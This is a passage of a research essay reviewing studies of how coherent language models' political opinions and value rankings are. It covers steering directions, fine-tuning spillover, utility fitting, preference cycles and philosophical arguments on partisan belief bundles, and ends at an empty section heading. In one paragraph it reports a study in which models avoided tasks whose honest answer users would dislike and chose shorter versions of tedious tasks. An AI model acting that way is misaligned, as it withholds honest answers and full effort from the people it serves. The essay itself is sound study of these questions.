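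After the direction was removed, some answers still leaned liberal and others now leaned conservative, so the direction doesn't account for all of the model's partisanship. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that there is only one such direction. It derives separate left–right directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models. In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, was very similar to the one for strong state authority, which the paper classes as right-wing (the similarity was 0.85). By a late layer, the two were no longer aligned (−0.17). A model may therefore represent economic and civil questions separately even if adjusting one overall direction can shift its answers on both.

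These experiments show that a model has internal states that can change many opinions at once. They don't show that changing one opinion changes the rest, because the researchers directly added the common element, something like $I$ in Coppock and Green's terms, instead of changing $Y_A$. The neuron study comes closer to connecting a change in one opinion to changes in others, since it started from models trained on a single topic.

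### Linked opinions or an inferred author

The spillover may occur because the model has linked its opinions, so that changing its view of taxes also changes its view of crime. Alternatively, the model may infer what kind of author would write the training answers, as a base model does with a text it continues, and then keep writing as that author. In that case, the changes in economics and criminal justice would have a common cause, and neither would produce the other.

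Graham and colleagues at least partly favour the second reading, and some of their results are hard to explain without it. In one experiment they used two sets of accurate answers about food safety, with the same content written in a plain scientific style or in the voice of a wellness magazine. The plain answers made GPT-4.1 slightly less credulous about health claims (by 0.06), and the wellness answers made it much more credulous (by 0.49). If links between beliefs caused the spillover, the two sets should have had similar effects because they stated the same facts, but their difference in tone suggests different authors.

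Training on answers that praised classical music moved the model to the right on most subjects but to the left on the environment. The researchers attribute this to the answers sounding like a snobbish music professor, whose politics are neither clearly left nor clearly right. Rewriting the economics answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot, while keeping their content, weakened their effect on the model's other opinions. This may be because a neutral style reveals less about the author. It may also be because the rewritten answers resemble what the model already writes, which left training less to change.

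The partisan directions also fit the author reading. Kim and colleagues found their direction by varying only the name of the politician whose statement the model had to write, and that direction then shifted opinions on nine issues. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that telling a model to adopt a liberal or conservative viewpoint reorganises its internal representations of common words without any training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B along the partisan direction and concludes that instruction tuning leaves the partisan structure intact. A base model would need such a structure to predict what different authors write.

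Tam further argues that the direction encodes the *user's* political identity, so that a model reflects people's politics back at them. The steering experiments don't establish this. Tam derived the direction from tweets and then changed the model's activations directly, so the model could be inferring the politics of either a text's author or the person asking.

Links between opinions could still play a part. The economics answers expressed political opinions, and a model could learn how those opinions relate to others as well as infer an author. Finding a single feature that produces the spillover wouldn't show which explanation is right, since the feature could represent a kind of person or a general political principle. Graham and colleagues propose testing whether one latent identity is responsible, but the test would need a way to identify it separately from the opinions that go with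 it.

A better test would keep the opinions the same and change what they imply about the author. In the 141-country study by Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, economically right-wing Americans tended to be socially conservative, while economically right-wing Austrians tended to be socially liberal. Researchers could train one copy of a model on free-market answers clearly written by an American, and another on the same answers clearly written by an Austrian. If the model infers what kind of person wrote the answers, the American version should make it more socially conservative and the Austrian version more socially liberal. If it links the opinions directly, both copies should move in the same direction. The researchers would first have to check that the model can reproduce the Austrian pattern, for example by asking it to predict individual Austrians' views.

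The two readings also differ on whether the spillover counts as dynamic constraint. Coppock and Green's formal definition requires only that the information work through something that affects both opinions, so an inferred author would qualify. Converse had in mind a person who changes one opinion and then has to change another to stay consistent, which is not what happens when a model switches to writing as a different author.

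### Why prompting is the closer comparison

These results don't show that language models have far more dynamic constraint than people. The human participants read an article and could accept or reject its argument. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters until it gives the chosen answers, which does not depend on persuasion, and Graham and colleagues made four training passes through their 200 answers. The experiments on people included nothing comparable. The nearest human counterpart may be the constant correction that politicians receive, though that covers many issues and the fine-tuning covered one.

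A prompt is more like an article, because the model reads it without any change to its parameters. Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into GPT-4.1's instructions, as examples of how it had responded and should respond. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning. The effect on the other subjects was much smaller, and the right-leaning examples had little effect on most of them. The result looks more like the human one, with a large change on the targeted subject and a small change elsewhere.

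Prompts can, however, have nearly as much effect as training. When Graham and colleagues applied their method to another team's data for training a model to claim that it was conscious, examples in the prompt produced nearly the same result on related questions as fine-tuning (27 and 32 per cent). The type of prompt also matters. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as a free-market economist strongly changed its tone but changed its views less coherently. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, found that explicit prompts changed the ideology of three models only slightly, while fine-tuning had a large effect. But their models included the small Phi-2, and the larger Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested closely followed a left-libertarian persona.

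Even the five examples don't fully match the human experiments, because they tell the model how to answer without giving it a reason to change its mind. They also stop working once removed from the prompt, whereas the articles still had some effect on people's opinions a month later. A more direct comparison would put one of Coppock and Green's articles in the prompt, ask all sixteen of their questions in separate calls, and check whether answers change on the three subjects the article doesn't cover. Answers on the article's own subject would probably change, since Alali and colleagues showed that a brief counterargument can reverse a model's stance.

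## Whether a model's preferences form a consistent ranking

Some of the strongest claims that language models hold coherent values rely on decision theory, where "coherent" has a different meaning. In this sense, a respondent's preferences are coherent if they rank all the outcomes without contradiction. Researchers can check this for a single model, because it doesn't depend on correlations across respondents. But a consistent ranking doesn't have to match any familiar bundle of political views.

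### Consistent preferences and cycles

Suppose Clara and Dan each choose between three policies, two at a time.

| Choice | Clara picks | Dan picks |
|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance or an abortion ban | Insurance | Insurance |
| An abortion ban or a tax cut | Ban | Ban |
| Public health insurance or a tax cut | Insurance | Tax cut |

Clara's ranking is consistent, even though her priorities are unusual for an American and we would have guessed her view on abortion wrongly from her view on health care. We can give the three policies 3, 2 and 1 points so that she always picks the one with more points. Economists call such a set of numbers a utility function.

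Dan's preferences form a cycle, so no set of numbers can represent them. Insurance would need more points than the ban, the ban more than the tax cut, and the tax cut more than insurance. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive. The classic argument against cycles is the "money pump". If Dan will pay a little to swap any policy for one he prefers, a trader can sell him one swap after another until he has his original policy again and less money.

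Someone can also have cyclical preferences and still hold very predictable opinions. A conservative might prefer a tax cut to a border wall, the wall to an abortion ban, and the ban to the tax cut. We could still predict which side she takes on each issue.

Both fields describe coherent views as lying on a single line, so their ideas of coherence are easy to confuse. In public opinion research, the line runs from the political left to the right, and each point on it is a respondent. In a utility function, the line runs from one respondent's worst outcome to their best, and each point on it is an outcome.

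### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models have largely coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model answered each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order.

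A model may not pick the same outcome every time, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve. Outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The gap between two outcomes, measured against their combined spread, is

$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If the average for $x$ is 1 higher than the average for $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

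Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by predicting choices on pairs of options they had left out. They predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's choices correctly, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from coin flips.

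None of this measures constraint. The researchers did compare preferences over 150 American policy proposals, and a single left–right component explained 74 per cent of the variance. But the comparison included more than 30 politicians and party averages simulated by Llama 3.3 70B, and the models themselves were close together. So most of that 74 per cent probably reflects how a model portrays politicians, which earlier sections showed to be a poor guide to its own opinions.

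Other researchers have found few cycles too. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000, but every model fell well short of a perfect score on at least one of the five other conditions tested. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences.

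Treating a well-fitting ranking as a model's values further assumes that the ranking exists in the model's individual choices and not only in their average, that it extends to new cases, and that it guides what the model does. Four studies from 2026 each challenge one of these assumptions.

### Moral rankings that change with the order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a ranking exists at all. They gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which wrong was worse. Each story violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. They used six sets of stories, from the most to the least severe, and showed each model every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

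In 60 per cent of the sets, the options each model favoured fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin flips would produce a ranking only 0.24 per cent of the time, because just 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible outcomes of 21 choices contain no cycle. But many of the preferences were weak. Only eight sets (13 per cent) still fitted a ranking when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90 per cent, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

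The rankings also depended heavily on which story came first. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. On one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Some differences between sets are reasonable because the stories differed, but the order of two stories should not affect which one a model chooses.

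Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their method could have hidden the same problem. If a model always picked whichever outcome came first, the average would be 50 per cent, and they would have recorded indifference instead of a contradiction. But this can't have happened very often with GPT-4o, which chose its preferred outcome 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Order could have determined its answer to at most about one pair in five, even if it was completely certain about all the others. Moral dilemmas between stories of similar severity are probably much more evenly balanced than a choice between a coffee mug and $5,000. Wasson and colleagues also tested only models with reasoning turned off. Their results are good evidence against a fixed ranking of moral principles in these models, but weaker evidence against rankings of outcomes that differ greatly in value.

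### One noisy ranking or several

Occasional cycles don't rule out a single ranking, since a respondent may make mistakes. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether mistakes could explain the inconsistencies they found. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four areas: the funniness of jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and which person a runaway car should hit.

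Their test was strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, it should prefer $i$ to $k$ at least as reliably as it makes the firmer of those two choices:

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})$$

Suppose a model chooses $i$ over $j$ 80 per cent of the time and $j$ over $k$ 70 per cent of the time. If it then chooses $i$ over $k$ only 60 per cent of the time, it violates the condition, even though its preferences don't form a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B's preferences did form a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

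Every model violated the condition in every area by more than chance would explain when the wording and order of the options were held fixed. Chawla and colleagues conclude that, if the noise is the same for every item, no single ranking could have produced these choices.

That proviso matters because Mazeika and colleagues' method allows the noise to differ between outcomes. Take three outcomes with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Their formula predicts that a model will choose the first over the second 84 per cent of the time and the second over the third 63 per cent, but the first over the third only 75 per cent, because the utility of the third is so uncertain. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though there is one ranking and no cycle. The violations therefore challenge the idea that a single ranking exists, but they don't refute the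 2025 model, as reliable cycles like the one with the athlete would.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and that its answers come from a mixture of them. Combining consistent rankings can produce a cycle. If three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Their statistical model draws one of up to five rankings for each choice, with ranking $k$ having probability $\pi_k$. It also allows for some choices at random. The effective number of rankings is

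$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k\right)$$

which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. These are some of the results:

| | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

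The mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and much better on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and area, one ranking was enough, so the violations there must have another cause, perhaps noise that differs between items.

A second ranking can also reflect confusion about a few items rather than a second set of values. Most of the models needed more than one ranking even for city populations, which are facts. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is actually 19th.

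Wasson and colleagues tested for mixtures of rankings too, and found that only 22 per cent of their sets were compatible with one. A mixture can't explain a model that always judges $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$ but doesn't always judge $x$ worse than $z$, because every ranking in the mixture would have to rank $x$ as worse than $z$.

The two studies may disagree because they handled order differently. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Chawla and colleagues used both orders and four wordings, and they list adding prompt order to their mixture model as future work. If a language model has one ranking when an item comes first and another when it comes second, pooling its answers could make them look like a mixture of rankings. Four of Wasson and colleagues' five models became compatible with a mixture once the researchers averaged the models' answers. Their test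 also made no allowance for random error, while the mixture model does. It is therefore too early to say that language models generally contain several rankings.

### Making an outcome better

A model that prefers $A$ to $B$ should also prefer an improved version of $A$ to $B$. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar used this to test whether a ranking extends to new cases in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions differed in quality or severity, such as the depth of a recession, rather than in the number of items.

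Sixteen configurations of language models compared all seven versions of the outcome with 30 unrelated statements. As the outcome improves, a model should never choose it less often over the same statement. On average, this held in only 59.5 per cent of cases. Yet the models ordered the versions correctly 97.3 per cent of the time when shown two of them side by side.

| | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
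|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one, which does not fit the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean a dip at only about one step in twelve. Most of the sequences rose overall. People with sensible preferences might also fail. Someone torn between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains will prefer a seaside hotel with breakfast to the same hotel without it. But breakfast may not be enough to settle the choice between the sea and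 the mountains, which could still change from day to day.

The scores also don't rank models reliably. A model passes a sequence if it rejects all seven versions every time, because its share never falls. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 58.0 per cent of sequences had a statistically clear trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. GLM-4.5's base version passed 10.1 per cent of its sequences, but the researchers calculated its scores from exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

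Ajayi and colleagues found the most failures on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. But only one outcome was about religion and three were about personal freedom, too few to support much of a conclusion about this. Overall, their study shows that models' rankings extend approximately to new cases, but not precisely enough for us to rely on small differences in utility.

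### Preferences that do not work as rewards

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's ranking guides its behaviour. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between policies and between lives to save, which included people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so the models had consistent preferences in the 2025 sense.

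The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. Three language models judged which version was better without knowing about the outcomes. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

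| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering outcomes that the models ranked highly had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Offering to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The models could have done better, because telling them to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

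These results show only that the rankings don't work as rewards for effort. A conscientious translator would do equally good work whether the fee went to save people in Peru or in Norway, and developers train assistants to be helpful whatever the cause. Preferences might still affect decisions that the model itself has to make. Consistent with this, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

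Wang and colleagues' study of task choices suggests the same. Models consistently avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, and they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious. The models had to begin the task they chose, so this is better evidence about behaviour than a choice between imaginary outcomes. But they were still choosing between two options in a prompt, and the study doesn't show whether models work less hard on tasks they would rather avoid.

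Preferences also carry over imperfectly between types of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences from direct questions and used them to predict choices in the final round of economic games, where there was no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

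### Whether several rankings amount to several bundles

If a model contains several rankings, each could be a bundle of views that a different context brings out. Human answers to the car dilemmas look somewhat like this. The main human ranking that Chawla and colleagues found, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 per cent, favours saving doctors, executives and other high-status people. Knowing that someone would save a doctor over a child therefore helps to predict their other choices, at least on this subject.

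Whether a model's rankings work as bundles of views depends on whether it keeps using the same ranking from one question to the next. Imagine a model with two equally likely rankings, one that favours left-wing policies on both taxes and abortion and one that favours right-wing policies on both. If it draws a ranking once per conversation, its answers on the two issues will correlate perfectly across conversations. If it draws a new ranking for every question, they won't correlate at all. Either way, it will choose the left-wing policy half the time on each issue. Chawla and colleagues' statistical model assumes a new draw for each choice, so a good fit doesn't show that the rankings work as bundles. Researchers could test this by asking about several issues in one conversation, repeating this many times, and checking whether the answers change together between conversations. They would have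 to rule out that the model was merely trying to agree with its earlier answers.

Context changes preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt gave it a reason related to pleasure, such as buying a special treat, as when the reason was practical. Reasoning may also matter. In a comment quoted in the forum post *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika reports that models valued the lives of different groups much more equally when they reasoned first. But neither example shows that a context brings out a whole set of related views.

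Sometimes context changes only how strong a preference is. Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Staircase of Ethics*, gave nine models 3,302 moral dilemmas that each became harder over five steps. The models saw their earlier decisions at every step. They favoured care throughout, and Gemini's preference for fairness grew from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Most preferences kept their direction, although several models turned against sanctity. This looks more like one set of priorities shifting as the dilemmas get harder than a switch between bundles of views.

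A model told to answer as a Republican changes its answers on many issues together. Persona prompts like this one are still the clearest case of context selecting a bundle of views. Nobody has yet shown that the rankings inferred from a model's choices without a persona prompt correspond to such personas.

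## Whether a coherent bundle is a sign of sound values

If a model took one party's side on every issue, its answers would be easy to predict, but they would not necessarily reflect sound values. Some philosophers argue that if the issues are unrelated, a person who agrees with one party on all of them has probably formed some of those opinions badly.

### The argument against the whole bundle

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008), calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither would be evidence for or against the other. Supporters of gun control are much more likely than other people to support abortion rights, although the two beliefs are logically unrelated. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), bases an argument about partisans on this pattern, using nine American issues that include abortion, immigration,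 the minimum wage, guns and policing. In a survey of 406 people that he cites, the first principal component explained 44 per cent of the variance in opinions on these issues, about what we would see if every pair of issues correlated at 0.37.

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The issues are unrelated, so a position on one gives no reason to take a particular position on another.
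2. People's opinions on them nevertheless form two opposed bundles.
3. If a partisan is justified in holding her side's whole bundle, her side must be reliably right about these issues.
4. In that case the other side, which disagrees on all of them, must be reliably wrong.
5. No plausible psychological process would make a large group reliably wrong about many unrelated issues.
6. So her side is probably not reliably right, and she should be less confident in her opinions.

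The fifth premise relies on a difference between being bad at finding the truth and being drawn to falsehood. If the public took a hard physics quiz, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. Someone who guessed on nine yes-or-no questions would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong, so we would not expect a second cluster of people who gave the wrong answer every time. Yet politics has two clusters. Huemer accepts that there could be a cluster of true political beliefs, but he thinks the presence of an opposite cluster strongly suggests that neither the liberal nor the conservative bundle is the true one.

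One mistake can cause errors on many issues if they all depend on it. Joshi gives the example of an engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and so gets every landing calculation wrong. For this reason he exempts libertarians and Marxists, whose positions may all follow from one principle. He also doesn't treat an unusual mixture of opinions as a sign of good reasoning, since someone who formed political opinions by reading tea leaves might well end up with five liberal views and four conservative ones.

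Huemer adds that some bundles combine opinions that count against each other. He observes that people who believe in animal rights are less likely than others to oppose abortion, though their broad view of which beings have rights might lead us to expect the opposite.

### Replies on behalf of partisans

One reply is that shared values explain how a whole group could go wrong, which denies the fifth premise. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these extra concerns mislead conservatives on exactly the issues that divide the parties, and a conservative could say that liberals overlook half of morality. Joshi considers this the most promising reply, but he worries that Haidt's questionnaire is circular. It measures concern for sanctity partly by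 asking whether chastity is an important virtue, which may just identify social conservatives.

Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann, in *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (2020), measured a shared value without asking about politics or sex. They asked about 15,000 people in seven countries to divide an imaginary $100 between a member of a group they belonged to, such as their neighbours, and a random person from their country. People who split the money equally are universalists, meaning that their altruism does not decline with social distance. In the United States, Australia, France, Germany and Sweden, universalists wanted more spending on welfare, the environment and foreign aid, and less on the military, police and border control. None of the other traits tested, including age, religiosity and income, was associated with the same pattern. This is good evidence that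 values contribute to the left–right bundle, although the survey covered only government spending, not issues such as abortion or gun laws.

Values also rarely settle a policy question without beliefs about facts. Joshi points out that someone who prioritizes helping the poorest could oppose a minimum wage because they expect it to put unskilled workers out of work. So people who share values also need to share many factual beliefs to end up with the same bundle.

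Partisans may get their opinions from the same sources, which is a second way to deny the fifth premise. Anyone who trusts a party that is wrong about many things will be wrong about many things too. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own side because they infer that it is more likely to be right, not out of loyalty. Joshi agrees that two people who have seen different evidence can rationally hold opposite bundles. But this applies equally to both sides, so a partisan still needs a reason to think that the other side's sources are the unreliable ones. According to *Political Deference*, people already need to know a great deal to identify whom they should follow. The reply is therefore better evidence that partisans are rational than that their opinions are true.

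A third reply is that the issues are related, contrary to the first premise. Joshi accepts that religious belief connects abortion with same-sex marriage, so a secular liberal could trace conservative errors on both to one mistake. Grouping issues this way reduces the problem, but only a single principle behind all nine would remove it. If there were five separate principles, the liberal would still have to explain why conservatives are wrong about all five, when someone guessing at random would get them all wrong only about once in 32 attempts.

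### Could one cluster be right about everything?

Brian Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, grants that the issues are unrelated but denies the fourth premise. In his model, everyone is somewhat better than chance on each question. Some people think independently, while the rest copy all the answers of a randomly chosen leader, who is no wiser than anyone else. If each independent thinker has a probability $p$ of being right on each of $n$ questions, the probability of a particular set of answers with $m$ right is

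$$p^m(1-p)^{n-m}$$

With ten questions and $p=0.6$, about 6,000 out of a million independent thinkers would get everything right. About 4,000 would give each of the ten sets of answers with a single error, and only about 100 would get everything wrong. The fully correct set of answers is therefore the most common one among them. The other clusters form because people copy a leader, not because anyone in the model is drawn to falsehood, and those leaders are right on an average of six questions out of ten.

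Hedden concludes that people who discover they are at the centre of one of two clusters should become more confident that they are right about everything. In the example, the probability rises from 0.6 per cent to about 50 per cent. But Hedden also accepts that, as Joshi recommends, they should become less confident in each answer on which the clusters disagree. Without other evidence, their confidence in each of these answers should fall from 60 to about 50 per cent. Both changes are possible because the disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong.

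In this model, if all independent thinkers are equally likely to be right, their answers to different questions don't correlate, because being right about one question doesn't make a thinker more likely to be right about the next. All the static constraint comes from the people who copied. Language models are more like the copiers, since they learned from what other people wrote, so agreement among many language models is not the independent agreement that Hedden's result requires.

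### One principle or a party coalition

If "left" and "right" each named a single principle, that would answer Joshi's argument. Hyrum and Verlan Lewis argue in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2022) that they don't. In Elliott Drago's *An interview with Hyrum and Verlan Lewis*, they contrast two theories. On the essentialist theory, all left-wing positions come from one underlying attitude, usually support for change, and all right-wing positions come from its opposite. On the social theory, which the brothers defend, people first attach themselves to a group, then adopt its positions, and later make up a story about how those positions fit together. This is close to what Converse called social constraint.

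Econlib, an economics website, describes two other proposed unifying principles. Thomas Sowell attributes political bundles to a "constrained" or "unconstrained" vision, and George Lakoff attributes them to unconscious beliefs about the family, with conservatives favouring a strict father.

The Lewises' best evidence is that parties change their positions without losing their supporters. Verlan Lewis, replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, notes that the original French left of the 1780s opposed the monarchy but favoured free markets. Huemer, in *Ideology Isn't About Ideas (2)*, observes that Republicans were hostile to Russia until 2016, and that most of them didn't object when the party changed its position.

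The brothers accept that some opinions belong together. Lewis agrees that someone who favours free markets at home has a reason to favour free trade abroad, but he denies that such local connections add up to a left and a right. On a University of Texas podcast, Caplan called the social theory 85 per cent true, while the Lewises maintained that it was 100 per cent true. Their position is hard to defend in full, because universalism predicted similar spending priorities in five countries with different party systems. People probably hold some of their party's positions because of their values and adopt many of the others because the party holds them.

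Comparisons between countries support this mixed account. In the 141-country study by Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, social and economic views were unrelated in most countries and the link between them was reversed in some, so no principle joins them everywhere. Enke and colleagues found that universalism explained little about policy views in Brazil and South Korea, except among rich and well-educated people. *The organization of political belief networks* (2022) reports that opinions are more densely connected where parties are more firmly institutionalised. In *What Explains Country-Level Differences in Political Belief* (2025), relations between parties and citizens also affected how coherent a public's beliefs were. Just under a third of that effect came from how central left–right identity was to people's other beliefs.

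This evidence has limits. Countries with strong parties differ from others in many ways, and Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no link between constraint and how far apart the parties were. Surveys also can't show which issues are logically unrelated, because people everywhere could overlook a good argument that connects two of them. And the same principle can justify different policies in different places, for example if a minimum wage reduces employment in one country but not in another.

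### Consistency with a principle

A person can be consistent across issues, in the sense that their opinions match a familiar bundle, without applying any principle consistently. A single aim can also lead someone to opinions that don't usually go together. The Lewises mention someone who wants stricter control of both guns and drugs in order to reduce violence, a combination that matches neither American party's bundle.

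Enke and colleagues found something similar when they described policies in more detail. Universalists generally wanted less military spending, but they supported it more than other people did when it paid for humanitarian missions. Conservatives were as willing as left-wingers to support redistribution when the money stayed in the local community. Each group applied the same value to different cases, even though its answers would seem contradictory on a left–right scale.

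### Models conditioned on a moral view

Yuan, Ma and colleagues, in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (January 2026), tested whether giving a language model a moral view changes its political position. They gave the model questionnaire answers describing its own morality, which either endorsed or rejected one value. They then asked it the 62 Political Compass questions. In a second version, the prompt only named the value. The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting each value across 12 models. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or towards authoritarianism, and each axis is 20 points long.

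| Value | Economic (answers) | Social (answers) | Economic (named) | Social (named) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.26 | −5.47 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −6.54 | −4.26 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.02 | 8.61 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 2.91 | 9.12 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 0.76 | 7.17 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 | −2.15 | 0.89 |

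The shifts are large, and the first five go in the directions Haidt's theory predicts. Some of the moral statements nearly repeat political ones. For instance, one authority item is about men and women having different roles, and the Political Compass has an item on whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. But this overlap can't explain most of the effect, because naming the value usually worked at least as well.

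It is less clear that the models were applying the values. Giving the utilitarian answers meant approving of acts such as throwing ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat to give the other 31 a chance. Those answers have little bearing on taxes or trade, yet they moved the models 2.35 points to the economic right. When the prompt said only that the model endorsed utilitarianism, agreement between the models on the direction of the shift fell from 0.75 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The utilitarian shifts were also larger when the models predicted another person's answers, and larger still when they chose positions to attract that person's vote. As with fine-tuning, the models may have been inferring what sort of person gives such answers.

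The researchers also surveyed 100 people from Britain and the United States about utilitarianism and deontology, and compared groups of 30. Those who mostly endorsed the utilitarian choices were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who didn't. Those who endorsed the deontological choices were 1.34 points further left and 1.52 points more libertarian. These differences run in the same directions as those of the models given questionnaire answers, but they are weak support. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, a difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.8. The participants already held their moral views, so the comparison can't show that those views caused their politics. The comparison also didn't cover the five values that moved the models most.

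### A coherence worth wanting

A model can match a party's bundle just by learning which answers usually go together, so the match is not a sign of sound values. A model would do better to treat similar cases alike whichever party benefits, and to change its answer when a relevant fact changes. Researchers could test this with pairs of policies like those Enke and colleagues used, which cover the same subject but help different people.

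Suppose a model holds that it is wrong to cause pain to any being that can feel it, unless there is a very strong reason. It opposes intensive animal farming, which most Americans would associate with the left. It accepts abortion before a fetus can feel pain but opposes it afterwards, except for serious medical reasons, and most Americans would associate that opposition with the right. A measure that counts left and right answers would make the model look inconsistent, yet we could predict its view on boiling lobsters alive if we knew whether it believed lobsters feel pain. If new research showed that fetuses begin to feel pain later than the model had thought, its position on abortion should change but its position on farming should not. The principle could still be mistaken, in which case the model would be wrong about farming, abortion and lobsters for the same reason.

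## What incoherence would mean for teaching AI systems values

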